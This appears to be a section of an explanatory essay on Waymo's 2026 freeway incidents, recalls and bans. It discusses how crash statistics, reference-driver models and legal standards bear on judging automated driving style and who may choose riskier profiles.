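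The complaints of 2026 are better documented. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused the service, recalled its 3,871 vehicles and returned to freeways in July. On November 5, three cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

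California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The DMV said the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

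On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. Both cover all 4,488 driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had finished the hand-signal update but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

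Recall filings are the best public evidence about causes because manufacturers must describe the defect in them. Three are especially useful here: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on flooding and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on construction zones.

| Fault | What the car did | Is it a fault of style? |
|---|---|---|
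| School buses | Stopped, then set off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out | Possibly |
| Flooded roads | Detected a possibly impassable lane and slowed, but might not stop | Probably, because it had detected the hazard |
| Construction zones | Put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or didn't recognize the zone | The first cause is, the second isn't |
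| Police traffic break | Tried to pass the patrol cars | Unclear |
| Hand signals | Obeyed an officer, then had a collision after losing sight of them | Mostly not |

The school-bus filing also mentions features meant to keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, which may reflect a trade-off between waiting and getting out of the way. The fix may not have worked. NHTSA opened a new query in November 2026, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

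None of this shows that assertiveness caused the faults. A car set to stop less readily could well drive through a flood, but even a cautious car would enter the closed lane if it didn't recognize the row of cones. Waymo could test whether assertiveness was the cause by replaying the same scenes with its older, more cautious settings.

### Rules that need interpreting

Strict rule-keeping would have prevented most of these incidents, because the law already required the cars to wait for the bus, stay out of closed lanes and obey the police. The incidents show that rule-keeping is a hard target to reach, since the car has to work out which rule applies, but they are not an argument against aiming for it.

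In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting his first traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves across the lanes to hold everyone back. He didn't know what it was, but he slowed down because the officer obviously didn't want anyone to pass. He argues that driving is social behavior as well as a set of rules. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco makes a similar point in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), saying that automated cars often can't understand context. The hand-signal collision is another example, because the rule "obey the officer" doesn't specify how long an order lasts once a truck hides the officer, though most people would assume it still applied.

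Faster reactions help only once the car has recognised that something is dangerous. At 50 km/h, reacting in 0.2 seconds instead of 1.2 shortens the stopping distance by 14 metres, which could easily save a pedestrian's life, but it doesn't help if the car detects a flood and continues driving.

Rules also leave much of driving style open. They often don't specify an exact headway or how gently to brake, and driving at 50 km/h past a crowd of children can be within the posted limit and still careless. Sometimes a car must bend a rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down van.

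### What crash comparisons measure

Waymo's strongest argument for its driving is its crash record. By June 2026 it claimed more than 170 million autonomous miles and 13 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers, according to The American Bazaar (2026). That is a reduction of about 92%. Potter gives Waymo's later figure as 95%.

These are the company's own claims, and each depends on how it estimates the human rate for comparable roads. People often don't report minor crashes, so the comparison is probably more reliable for serious ones. But serious crashes are rare. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, and at that rate 170 million miles would produce about two. A fleet exactly as dangerous as average would have none about 13% of the time, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would be weak evidence of a lower death rate.

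The totals are also weak evidence about particular situations. Waymo can be much safer than people overall and still be dangerous near road workers. Public freeway rides had been running for only about six months when Waymo paused them in May. The reported construction-zone incidents caused no collisions, so the crash rate doesn't include them, however frightening they were for the road crew.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per million miles is falling. The falling rate is mildly reassuring about Waymo's shift to more assertive driving, though Waymo changed many other things over the same period.

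The average human driver is also an easy standard to meet, because the average includes drunk drivers and people reading their phones. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, said in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* that self-driving cars need "to be held to a higher standard".

### Modeling a competent driver

One higher standard is a driver who is sober and watching the road. Waymo built a model of such a driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", which mainly predicts when that driver would react to a threat. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) uses it as a benchmark for Waymo's car in reconstructed fatal crashes. In 2022 Waymo reported that in similar simulations the model avoided 62.5% of collisions and Waymo's car avoided 75%. The original crashes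 were all fatal, so the model driver did far better than the people involved, but this doesn't mean it would do that much better in ordinary traffic.

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a successor, the Reference Driver or ReD, developed with TU Delft. It models the whole response, including whether to brake or swerve. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe how it works:

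1. The model sees only how large another vehicle looks and how fast its image is growing. Below a certain rate it notices nothing, as with a person following a distant car.
2. It imagines many ways the other vehicle might move, and favors those that follow norms such as staying in lane. If the vehicle breaks a norm, the model stops assuming that it will comply.
3. It adds up its surprise, meaning how badly the current plan now fits what it wants to happen.
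4. When the total reaches a threshold, it considers a limited number of new plans and picks the best. A good plan avoids a collision or makes it less severe, keeps a safety margin, stays in lane, holds the desired speed and avoids harsh braking or steering. Plans can also earn credit for reducing uncertainty.
5. It carries out the first action, with human limits. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds, for example.

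The threshold largely determines how quickly the model driver reacts. If surprise grows by 2 units a second, a threshold of 1 produces a decision after half a second and a threshold of 2 after a full second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 metres in that extra half second, enough to change the judgement of a collision from one the automated car should have avoided to one that was unavoidable.

Schumann and colleagues fitted such parameters by hand to human data on two situations, one in which a car ahead brakes suddenly and one in which an oncoming car cuts across. They then kept the same values for a third, in which a car turns into the driver's path at an intersection. They report that the model closely reproduced what people did. This is good evidence that the model describes attentive human drivers, especially because it succeeded in the third situation without refitting.

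Waymo calls the reference driver model careful and competent, but the researchers tuned it to match what people did. That match is not evidence that those people drove competently, which has to be judged separately. The model also needs a desired speed and a safety margin, which are the style choices in dispute, so someone has to decide, for example, whether the reference driver travels at 50 or 57.

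Waymo is helping to define the standard for its own cars, since it and its research partners currently do most of that work. It has released the research code for non-commercial use and is working with regulators and standards bodies, which should help. It would be better if a regulator fixed the standard's parameters before seeing how any company's car performs.

*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes training a large model on human driving and using it to benchmark safety, comfort, travel time and energy use. But the standards would come from typical drivers, so if those drivers usually speed, the standards would allow speeding unless someone corrected them.

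### What the law requires

British law judges human drivers against the standard of a careful and competent driver. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of such a driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall.

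This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but it doesn't specify what headway to keep. Courts fill in such details for human drivers case by case, usually after something has gone wrong, but a manufacturer needs them in advance for thousands of situations.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, is more detailed. It requires the system not to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance includes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. At 100 km/h, a car travels 32 metres in the 1.15 seconds before braking starts. These numbers make the test repeatable, but they cover emergencies and not everyday courtesy. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) also cites a validation study of such models whose title includes the question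 "How competent and careful are they really?"

The United States has no equivalent national test of driving style. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, usually after complaints or crashes. States control permits. Freedom Bunker reports that rules California adopted in April 2026 let police cite a company when its driverless car breaks traffic law.

### Who may choose a riskier style

A passenger who asks for a faster ride gets all of the time saved, while other people bear some of the risk. Suppose a hurried profile saves one minute per trip and injures one additional person outside the car per million trips. No user would notice the danger, but if 100,000 cars each made two trips a day with that profile, they would injure 73 more people a year.

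Consent can't justify this, because the people outside the car haven't given any. Saying that the driver is responsible, as NHTSA did about Mad Max, doesn't help much either. That may be legally correct for a supervised car, but the manufacturer designed the profile and is the only one with enough data to know how dangerous it is. A robotaxi may have no driver to hold responsible. Under British law, when an authorized car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and a company is responsible instead.

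It seems reasonable to let passengers choose anything that mainly affects themselves, such as how gently the car takes a curve. Speeding and close passes are different because they put others at risk. A manufacturer that offers a hurried profile should at least have to publish that profile's crash and near-miss rates separately. People tend to select such a profile on faster roads or when they are late, so any comparison with other profiles would need to cover similar trips.
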